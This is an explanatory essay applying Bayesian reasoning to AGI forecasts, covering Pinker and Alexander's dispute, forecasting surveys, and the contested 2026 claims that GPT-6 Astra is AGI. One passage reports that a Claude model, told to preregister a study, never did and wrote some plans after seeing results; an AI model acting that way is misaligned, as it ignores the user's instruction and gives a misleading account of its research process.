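In the discussion that followed, the author said that a high score on the puzzles within a few years would show some progress towards AGI, and that continued low scores would show that progress was slow. Even a score of 100% would not show that a system was an AGI. By 2026 the best systems could solve most of the puzzles. By the author's own account, this is evidence of progress, so it should have reduced their confidence.

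Suppose the author began with a credence of 0.95 that there would be no AGI by 2030, and thought such a fast improvement had a 90% chance if AGI was that close and a 30% chance if not. Seeing the improvement should then lower the odds against AGI by 2030 from 19:1 to 19:3, which is a credence of 0.86. The author could keep the prediction and still admit that one of the reasons for it had failed.

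One reader offered instead to bet up to $10,000 against AGI arriving soon, or against the large effects people expect from it, such as changes in unemployment, economic growth or energy use. These effects are easier to judge than AGI itself because governments already measure them. But they are less direct evidence of AGI, which might exist for some time before it had much effect on the economy.

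### Why success and failure cannot both count as support

In 1631 the priest Friedrich Spee described how courts condemned women accused of witchcraft. The courts treated a bad life as proof of guilt, and a good life as proof too, on the grounds that witches try to seem virtuous. The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* uses Spee's account to illustrate the rule that a prior must equal the probability-weighted average of the credences that might replace it. This rule is why a failed search counts as evidence.

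The same rule applies to forecasts. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.90 that AGI will arrive by 2040, and is 95% sure that AI systems will pass some test next year. If a pass would raise her credence to 0.92, a fail must lower it to *x*, where:

0.90 = 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × x

This gives *x* = 0.52. She expects to gain a little but would lose a great deal if she were wrong. If she says failing the test would hardly change her mind, passing it should hardly change her mind either.

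The forecaster who made the 2030 prediction reasonably complained that people who expect a sudden leap in AI's abilities can reconcile that theory with almost any level of performance today. If weak systems are what we would expect to see shortly before the leap, they are no evidence against it. But then people who hold the theory also cannot treat each impressive new system as evidence that the leap is near.

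Sceptics can make the same mistake. If a system's failure on a test shows that it lacks general intelligence, then a later system's success should be some evidence that it has it, unless there is independent evidence that the test was flawed or that the system had seen the answers. Anyone who finds such flaws only in the tests that AI systems pass is treating every result as evidence against general intelligence, much as Spee's judges treated whatever the accused did as evidence of guilt.

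Spee could see the problem because he heard many confessions, while someone who follows a single case hears only one branch of the argument. According to the essay, scientists write down their predictions in advance for this reason.

### Alexander and Pinker

In September 2026, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to debate the risks of AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He added that bets should be about verifiable predictions, not about which speaker persuades an audience.

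In a reply to that letter, Alexander listed occasions when, he says, Pinker had doubted that AI would become more intelligent than it already was. He dates the first to 2019, around the release of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. The second was a discussion in 2022, after the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies were on a table if someone put down two and then added one. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures, and says Pinker guessed they would not. In 2023 Pinker wrote that AI systems still could not infer that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

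The 2022 prediction is easier to check than the 2023 remark. As Alexander describes it, the prediction was about particular mistakes that anyone could test for in the next model. It failed, because GPT-4 could add two and one. In the 2023 remark, Pinker only expressed a doubt, and he gave no deadline and didn't say what would have to grow exponentially. AI systems have improved enormously since then, but whether that improvement has been exponential depends on the measure.

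The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took part in the 2022 discussion, recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that Pinker, Marcus and others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. GPT-3 was new evidence for everyone, but it could not show whose reaction was correct. GPT-4 was a better test because they had disagreed in advance about what it would be able to do.

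Pinker has accepted part of the criticism, admitting that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his open letter. He still holds that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to superintelligent machines. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and not at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

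Pinker can consistently give up the forecast and keep this theory, but the theory also has to be tested against evidence. Alexander cites research finding that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on a wide range of tests. If systems that were better at translation had usually been worse at programming, that would have supported Pinker, so the opposite finding should count somewhat against him. It doesn't refute his view, because the remaining 20% leaves room for large differences, and because abilities can rise together even if there is no limit on what each system lacks.

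An earlier statement of Pinker's would be harder to refute. *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI Feb 2023* reports that he called AGI an incoherent idea, and infers that he thinks AGI is impossible. One success would refute the claim that AGI is impossible, but someone who thinks the idea is incoherent can deny that any system could count as a success. Critics would have to persuade that person that a definition of AGI makes sense before they could offer an example.

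Alexander's main argument is also about an eventual claim. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI will exceed human intelligence. The prediction about the next model can be refuted whenever a company releases one. The prediction that AI will exceed human intelligence has no date, and it does not follow from each model being better than the last. For example, successive models might score 50, 75, 87.5 and so on, each closing half of the remaining gap to a limit of 100, while people score 110. Every model would then be better than the last, but none would ever reach the human score.

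Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but replies that nobody has a compelling argument for placing the limit at any particular point, such as just below human ability. This is a good reason not to be confident that AI will stop short of human ability. But a sceptic only needs to give some credence to a limit below human level, without knowing where it is, and Alexander has to show how small that credence should be.

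Pinker makes a similar complaint about Alexander's estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI, which have ranged from one in five to one in three. He notes that Alexander has attached no dates to them. No number of years without a catastrophe can show that an undated estimate was wrong.

### Revising a forecast and rescuing it

Forecasters aren't necessarily dodging if AGI is always twenty years away, as the joke goes, because a forecaster's median date can move later every year without her changing her mind. Suppose she thinks that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any year in which it has not already arrived. The chance that it arrives within 14 years is then just over one half. If it fails to arrive next year, the chance that it arrives within the following 14 years is the same, so her median date moves one year later.

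Her record can still count against her. If she put the chance of AGI at 5% a year, the probability of 50 years without it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. For a rival who put the chance at 1% a year, it is about 61%, so the record favours the rival by a factor of nearly eight. One can tell whether a forecaster is avoiding refutation by checking the probabilities she gave to the years that have passed and whether she accepts that the record counts against her.

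She may also have an explanation for her mistake. *Evidence and Elimination* (Costa, 2025) compares two cases in which a planet did not move as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers explained the odd path of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and found Neptune. They tried the same explanation for Mercury, but the evidence ruled out a suitable planet closer to the sun. Einstein's general relativity accounted for Mercury's path without any adjustment. An added assumption can therefore legitimately save a theory if it makes the observations much more probable and survives its own tests.

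A forecaster whose predicted date for AGI passes without it could say that AI systems turned out to need better long-term memory. This is a reasoned revision if she has some evidence for it and says what should happen once developers improve the memory. If they improve it and the systems still cannot do the jobs she predicted, her revised forecast has failed too. If she only adds ten years to the date, she gives no new reason to believe her forecast.

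Costa uses probability to explain why freely adjusting a theory weakens the support it gets from evidence. That support depends on the probability the theory gave to the evidence on average, across all the settings it allowed, and not on its best fit after someone has tuned it. Suppose one forecaster would move her date after every failure for a century, so in effect she gives each year from 2027 to 2126 a 1% chance. Another spreads her credence evenly over the ten years from 2036 to 2045, giving each a 10% chance. If AGI arrives in 2040, the first forecaster can say she predicted it, since 2040 will be her latest date, but the result will support the second forecast ten times as strongly.

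### Separating "ever" from "by when"

Some surveys ask separately whether AGI will arrive and when. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey of the institute's panel of AI experts from April and May 2026. Under the survey's demanding definition, an AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting other events, was 2047.

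This question has a date, a definition and a judge. Asking about arrival "before 2100" is close enough to asking about "ever" to separate doubts about whether AGI will arrive from doubts about when. An expert who gave both of the panel's median answers would have a credence of 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, that AGI will arrive by 2050. Reporting only the median year would suggest 0.5. The institute has also said that recent AI test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, so these dates may well move earlier.

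In July 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second. Each question lists tests that a system has to pass, including the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* for the weaker system and assembling a model car for the stronger one. A median of 2032 means that forecasters collectively see an even chance of the stronger system by then. It doesn't show how the remaining probability is split between later dates and never.

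These forecasts are about 18 years apart, but they answer different questions, so the gap doesn't show how much the two groups disagree. The same person could expect a system to pass Metaculus's tests in 2032 and expect no system to outperform nearly all professionals in every desk job until 2050.

### Losing support without being refutable

Many Bayesians would say that Popper's distinction matters less than it seems. Costa notes that Popper later held that no single observation decisively refutes a theory, and that scientists reject one only when they have a better rival. Costa calls this elimination, which happens once a theory's probability has become negligible compared with its rivals'. On this view, the claim that someone will eventually build AGI can be eliminated even though it is irrefutable, because every year without AGI favours the rival claim that nobody ever will.

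We can test this reply with numbers. The three people in the table all have a credence of 0.85 that someone will build AGI, but they differ about when. The first two think that if AGI is ever going to arrive, it has the same chance of arriving each year until it does. The third is sure that it will take at least 200 years.

| If AGI will ever arrive, its chance in each year | Credence after 100 years without AGI | Years without AGI until the credence falls below 0.05 |
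|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.43 | 232 |
| 0.2% | 0.82 | about 2,340 |
| None for the first 200 years | 0.85 | more than 200 |

The reply succeeds for the first person, who would come close to disbelief in less than three centuries, and in principle it succeeds for the others too. If a person gives some credence to "never", and her credences for the separate years add up to her credence in "ever", a long enough run of failures will bring her credence that AGI will eventually arrive as close to zero as anyone likes. No finite run will bring it to exactly zero, so Popper was right that such a run cannot refute the claim.

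But, as in Davidson's model, failures count as evidence against AGI only to the extent that a person expected success. The claim that AGI will arrive eventually doesn't specify how probable a century without it would be, so that probability has to come from a person's forecast of when AGI will arrive. Two believers can therefore reasonably hold credences of 0.43 and 0.82 after the same century of failure. If someone says that AGI will certainly arrive some day but refuses to give even rough probabilities for any date, nobody can work out how much a year without it should count against her claim.

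## The claim of September 2026 that AGI has arrived

People can test a claim that AGI already exists by examining the system in question, without waiting for a deadline. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within days two prominent executives said that AGI was here. Researchers had plenty of test results to argue about but did not agree on what an AGI would have to do.

### What Brockman and Huang said

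At the launch briefing, Greg Brockman predicted that people would look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, adding, "I think it might be about this model." He also called it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He considered Astra's ability to operate a computer, for example to fill in forms and work through spreadsheets, particularly important.

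His own opinion was that "we're there", but he left reporters to decide for themselves. One of them asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. He replied, according to the technology writer M.G. Siegler, that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. He described AGI instead as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim in its launch materials.

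Brockman was less definite about the model in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that AI was about to cross most people's threshold for AGI, and that "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model". He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but that it had not happened that way.

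On 6 September, Jensen Huang wrote on X, "AGI has arrived." He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and who had just called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 NVIDIA chips and that 400,000 more were coming. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that NVIDIA had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February.

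Huang's financial interest makes his statement weak evidence, though it doesn't make his claim false. If he would have been almost as likely to post it about an impressive model that fell short of AGI, the likelihood ratio of the post is close to 1. Brockman has an interest too, but he has seen results that outsiders have not, so he may have better grounds for his opinion than they have for adopting it.

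### How Astra did on proposed tests

AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. It pointed out that there is no generally accepted test, and that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified one. These are some of the scores it collected, most of them reported by OpenAI:

| Test | What it covers | Astra's score |
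|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through a text-based command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-level questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automating work that takes many steps | 41.4% |

Astra's score was nearly perfect in mathematics but far from perfect in office work. These figures don't include human scores on the same tests, so a score of 41.4% doesn't show that Astra is worse than people. The figures do show progress. Business Standard reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, while its predecessor took 75 minutes and scored 65.7%.

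For two of the older tests, AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. One is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a written conversation. The other is the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain from how they built it.

Nobody had directly tested Astra on some other abilities researchers have proposed as signs of general intelligence. AGI Society's list includes the Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the Employment Test, in which a machine has to do jobs people are paid to do. None of the scores in the table comes from a robot. The missing results don't count as failures, and they matter only if the definition of AGI requires those abilities.

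Within days of the launch, OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and verify it. As AGI Society observes, abilities spread across several systems do not show that any one system has them all.

### Why one model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

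The most disputed result is from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games. The games come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game responds to each action, and plan a way to win. People can solve every game. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives Astra's best score as 62.7% on one set-up and 99.9% on another.

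The set-ups differ in how much of its reasoning the model can keep between moves. On the Standard set-up, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other set-up, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work. With this set-up, Astra's score hardly depended on its reasoning effort. At the low effort setting, Astra scored 17.5% on the Standard set-up and 98.0% with the Provider Adapter.

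ARC Prize ran both set-ups itself, although The Next Web describes the second as OpenAI's own. The Standard set-up is better for comparing models from different companies because they all play under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, who remember what they were just thinking. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard set-up, and Astra did not meet that requirement.

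The test also measures how efficiently a player learns. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before launching the test, ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, and now acknowledges that it did not.

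ARC Prize still does not call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently, and the games cover only a small part of that. Their rules are fixed, their goals are closed-ended, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result, which is rarely true of running a business or raising a child. ARC Prize had already said when it launched the test, before Astra's result, that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

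### What Marcus and Walsh objected to

Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. That is a fair description of Huang's post. Before Astra came out, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had already made a broader objection in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that high benchmark scores are often easy to game and do not show that a system can cope flexibly with the real world.

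ARC-AGI-3 partly addresses this objection, because its players face unfamiliar games without instructions. Marcus gave Astra some credit for its play, and gleem's forum post in *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes him as saying that multiple reports suggested a genuine advance. He also felt vindicated, because he had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and Astra had invented a compact algebraic shorthand to track the games.

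Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was very confident that people could find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" but Astra cannot. He added that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

Walsh's prediction, like the claim about the white raven, is hard to refute because there would always be another task to try. He could fix this by asking an independent group to choose 1,000 tasks that most eight-year-olds can do, and saying how many Astra would have to pass. It is also unclear how much one failure should count. If AGI means matching people at almost all cognitive tasks, a system could fail at a few trivial ones and still qualify.

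Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the definitions. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", and she asks which humans, and smarter at what. She does not believe that Astra is an AGI, because she thinks no definition is stable enough to judge it by. This is a good reason to withhold belief, but believing that Astra falls short would require a stable definition too.

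### A later model and Hassabis's forecast

In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, wrote in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that a later model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, was "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". His reason was that it is excellent at some parts of a task and well below human ability at others. He counts an AI as AGI if it equals most human experts at most of the intellectual work that people can do on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most of what most jobs involve.

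He reached this view by giving it difficult projects. It turned a small keyboard into a game console and wrote six games for it. The games worked on the first try, although he knew of no public instructions for the device. When he asked it to launch a business, it read public agendas from 201 local governments and planned a service for equipment sales reps. The plan would have impressed him if it had come from a team of MBA students. He stopped before finding out whether it could run the business.

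Its weaknesses were mostly in judgement. A literature course it designed was accurate but joyless, and when he asked for something beautiful it made a children's game about ringing bells. It could correct such problems within minutes but did not notice them itself. It also wrote a research paper with a clever design, but it answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything, so the paper grew to 182 pages. He had told it to preregister the study, but it never did, and it wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results.

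One user chose these tasks and judged most of the results himself, so his trials cannot establish how the model compares with most experts. But he describes the failures in enough detail for others to check whether the next model repeats them.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, still puts AGI in the future. In October 2026 he told *The Wall Street Journal*'s magazine that it could arrive in two to three years, which would be 2028 or 2029. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, published by Tom's Guide, reports that his estimate was five to ten years in December 2025 and about 2030, possibly sooner, in May 2026.

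In an April interview he named several problems that researchers still had to solve. AI models do not keep learning from new experience, and they lose track of information over long tasks, make basic reasoning mistakes, and perform inconsistently. He was not judging Astra, which had not yet been released, but testers could check any new model for each of these problems.

Hassabis said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." If he expects his next revision to bring the date nearer too, he should bring it nearer now. He has also acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology seriously, which is a reason to give his forecast slightly less weight.

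### Why the scores cannot settle the question

The likelihood ratio of a test result depends on what "AGI" means. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found researchers using very different standards. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks language models became general when they mastered language, as he said in 2023 with Peter Norvig. By that definition, AGI arrived years before Astra. Joscha Bach, an early promoter of the idea of AGI, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data and use far less computing power. Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 does not show that it meets that standard, because the test counts actions in the game and not the data and computing power the system needed to learn beforehand.

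The following example uses invented numbers. Under a learning definition, a system is an AGI if it can learn unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people. Under a memory definition, it must also retain what it learns over months of work. Before a new model takes a test made of unfamiliar games, a forecaster divides her credence among three kinds of system that it might be:

| Kind of system | Credence before | Chance of a near-perfect score | Credence after such a score |
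|---|---|---|---|
| Learns efficiently and retains it for months | 0.05 | 90% | 0.07 |
| Learns efficiently but soon forgets | 0.65 | 90% | 0.91 |
| Does not learn efficiently | 0.30 | 5% | 0.02 |

The model gets a near-perfect score. Under the learning definition, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, and her credence that the model is an AGI rises from 0.70 to 0.98. Under the memory definition, the ratio is only about 1.4, because most systems that fail this definition would have done well on the games anyway. Her credence rises from 0.05 to 0.07.

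She would learn much more about the memory definition from a memory test. Suppose a system that retains what it learns for months has an 80% chance of passing such a test, and any other system has a 2% chance. A pass would raise her credence from 0.07 to 0.75, and a failure would lower it to about 0.015.

This resembles a real disagreement. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition divides 100 points equally among ten abilities, including long-term memory storage. ZDNet Korea's *GPT-5는 기억상실증 걸린 천재… MIT·스탠퍼드의 AGI진단, 근거는?* reports that GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57, and that both got zero for memory storage. A model with that zero could score at most 90, however well it did on unfamiliar games.

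Two people could therefore agree on every number in the forecaster's table and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because they define the term differently. More testing would not settle the disagreement. They could make progress by setting the term aside and asking whether the model retains what it learns for months.

### Passing old tests and changing the standards

Sceptics often point out, correctly, that machines without general intelligence have passed tests that people once thought would require it. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could only play chess. Infobae's *El desafío de medir la verdadera inteligencia artificial general* (2025) gives a later example, GPT-4.5, which could pass for a person in short conversations but still made mistakes such as miscounting the letters in a simple word.

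A test-taker can also succeed by using a shortcut. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it. A capable test-taker may also fail because the procedure is unfamiliar, which might partly explain Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3.

Passing a test is weaker evidence of general intelligence once people know that a narrow system can do it. If they had thought such a system had a 5% chance of passing and an AGI a 90% chance, they would have considered a pass 18 times as likely from an AGI. If they then learn that narrow systems pass 60% of the time, that ratio falls to 1.5. This is why playing chess well is no longer much evidence of general intelligence. The same reasoning is a weaker objection to Astra, because one model does advanced mathematics,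 operates a computer and learns unfamiliar games, so a narrow talent cannot explain all of its results.

Others complain that doubters raise their standards whenever a machine succeeds. Musser agrees that the field used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after each advance, including those in chess, Go and chatbots. Forrester makes the complaint about Marcus, who helped to write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but answered Huang with a list of ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Completing at least eight would be strong evidence that an AI is general. Some of the tasks, such as making a Nobel-calibre discovery, are beyond almost everyone, so they seem closer to a test for superintelligence.

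Marcus published the list in 2024, before both the definition and Astra, so he did not invent a harder standard in response to the model. But someone with two published standards can still choose the one that a new system fails. He could avoid this by saying in advance which one he will use to judge whether a system is AGI.

A doubter who dismisses tests one at a time can also underestimate the evidence they provide together. If passing each of five independent tests has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, passing all five has a ratio of about 7.6, which raises a credence of 0.2 to about 0.65. Real tests overlap, so the combined ratio would be smaller, but it could still be considerable.

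People who claim that AGI has arrived can change their standards too. OpenAI's own definition covers most economically valuable work. Astra's score of 41.4% on automating workflows does not show that it meets this definition, and Brockman presented no evidence that it does. Instead, he spoke of a feeling and a spiritual concept. Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne* calls this a convenient shift, because nobody can refute AGI as long as it is a feeling. Information Age reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

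Changing a standard is reasonable when someone finds a specific fault in the old one and says what would satisfy the new one. ARC Prize does much of this when it replaces tests that AI systems have mastered. It explains what Astra's success shows and what the games don't test, and it is now considering how to test open-ended innovation.

### What to write down before the next model

An open-minded person could have protected herself from these arguments by writing down her standard before Astra's release. She needed to define AGI, for example as "one AI system that can do almost any cognitive task as well as a well-educated adult, including learning a new job over several months", and to choose the tests, who would run them and the pass marks. She also needed to estimate how likely the system was to pass if it was an AGI, and how likely if it was not.

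She should have specified the set-up as well. Suppose her credence that Astra would be an AGI was 0.3, and she set a pass mark of 90% on ARC-AGI-3. She thought an AGI had an 80% chance of passing and anything less had a 10% chance. If she had chosen the Standard set-up, Astra's 62.7% would be a failure, and her credence should fall to about 0.09. If she had chosen the Provider Adapter, its 99.9% would be a pass, and her credence should rise to about 0.77.

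Once she has seen both scores, she has to consider both, and she should notice that 62.7% is much better than zero. But if she had written nothing down, she could easily have convinced herself that the score she liked was the one that mattered all along.

Suppose someone considers all the results and gives the claim that AGI has arrived a credence of 0.4. Nobody has tested whether Astra can learn a new job over several months, so she suspends judgement and can say which test would help her decide. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI has since abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, so she may have to wait until a different model can be tested this way.

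She can still become more confident that someone will build AGI eventually. Suppose her credence in that claim was 0.80 before the launch, and she thinks a system as capable as Astra had a 50% chance of existing by now if AGI will ever be built and a 20% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 2.5, so her credence should rise to about 0.91. Someone who thinks that language models are a dead end, or who accepts the argument that human-level AI is intractable, might use a ratio closer to 1.
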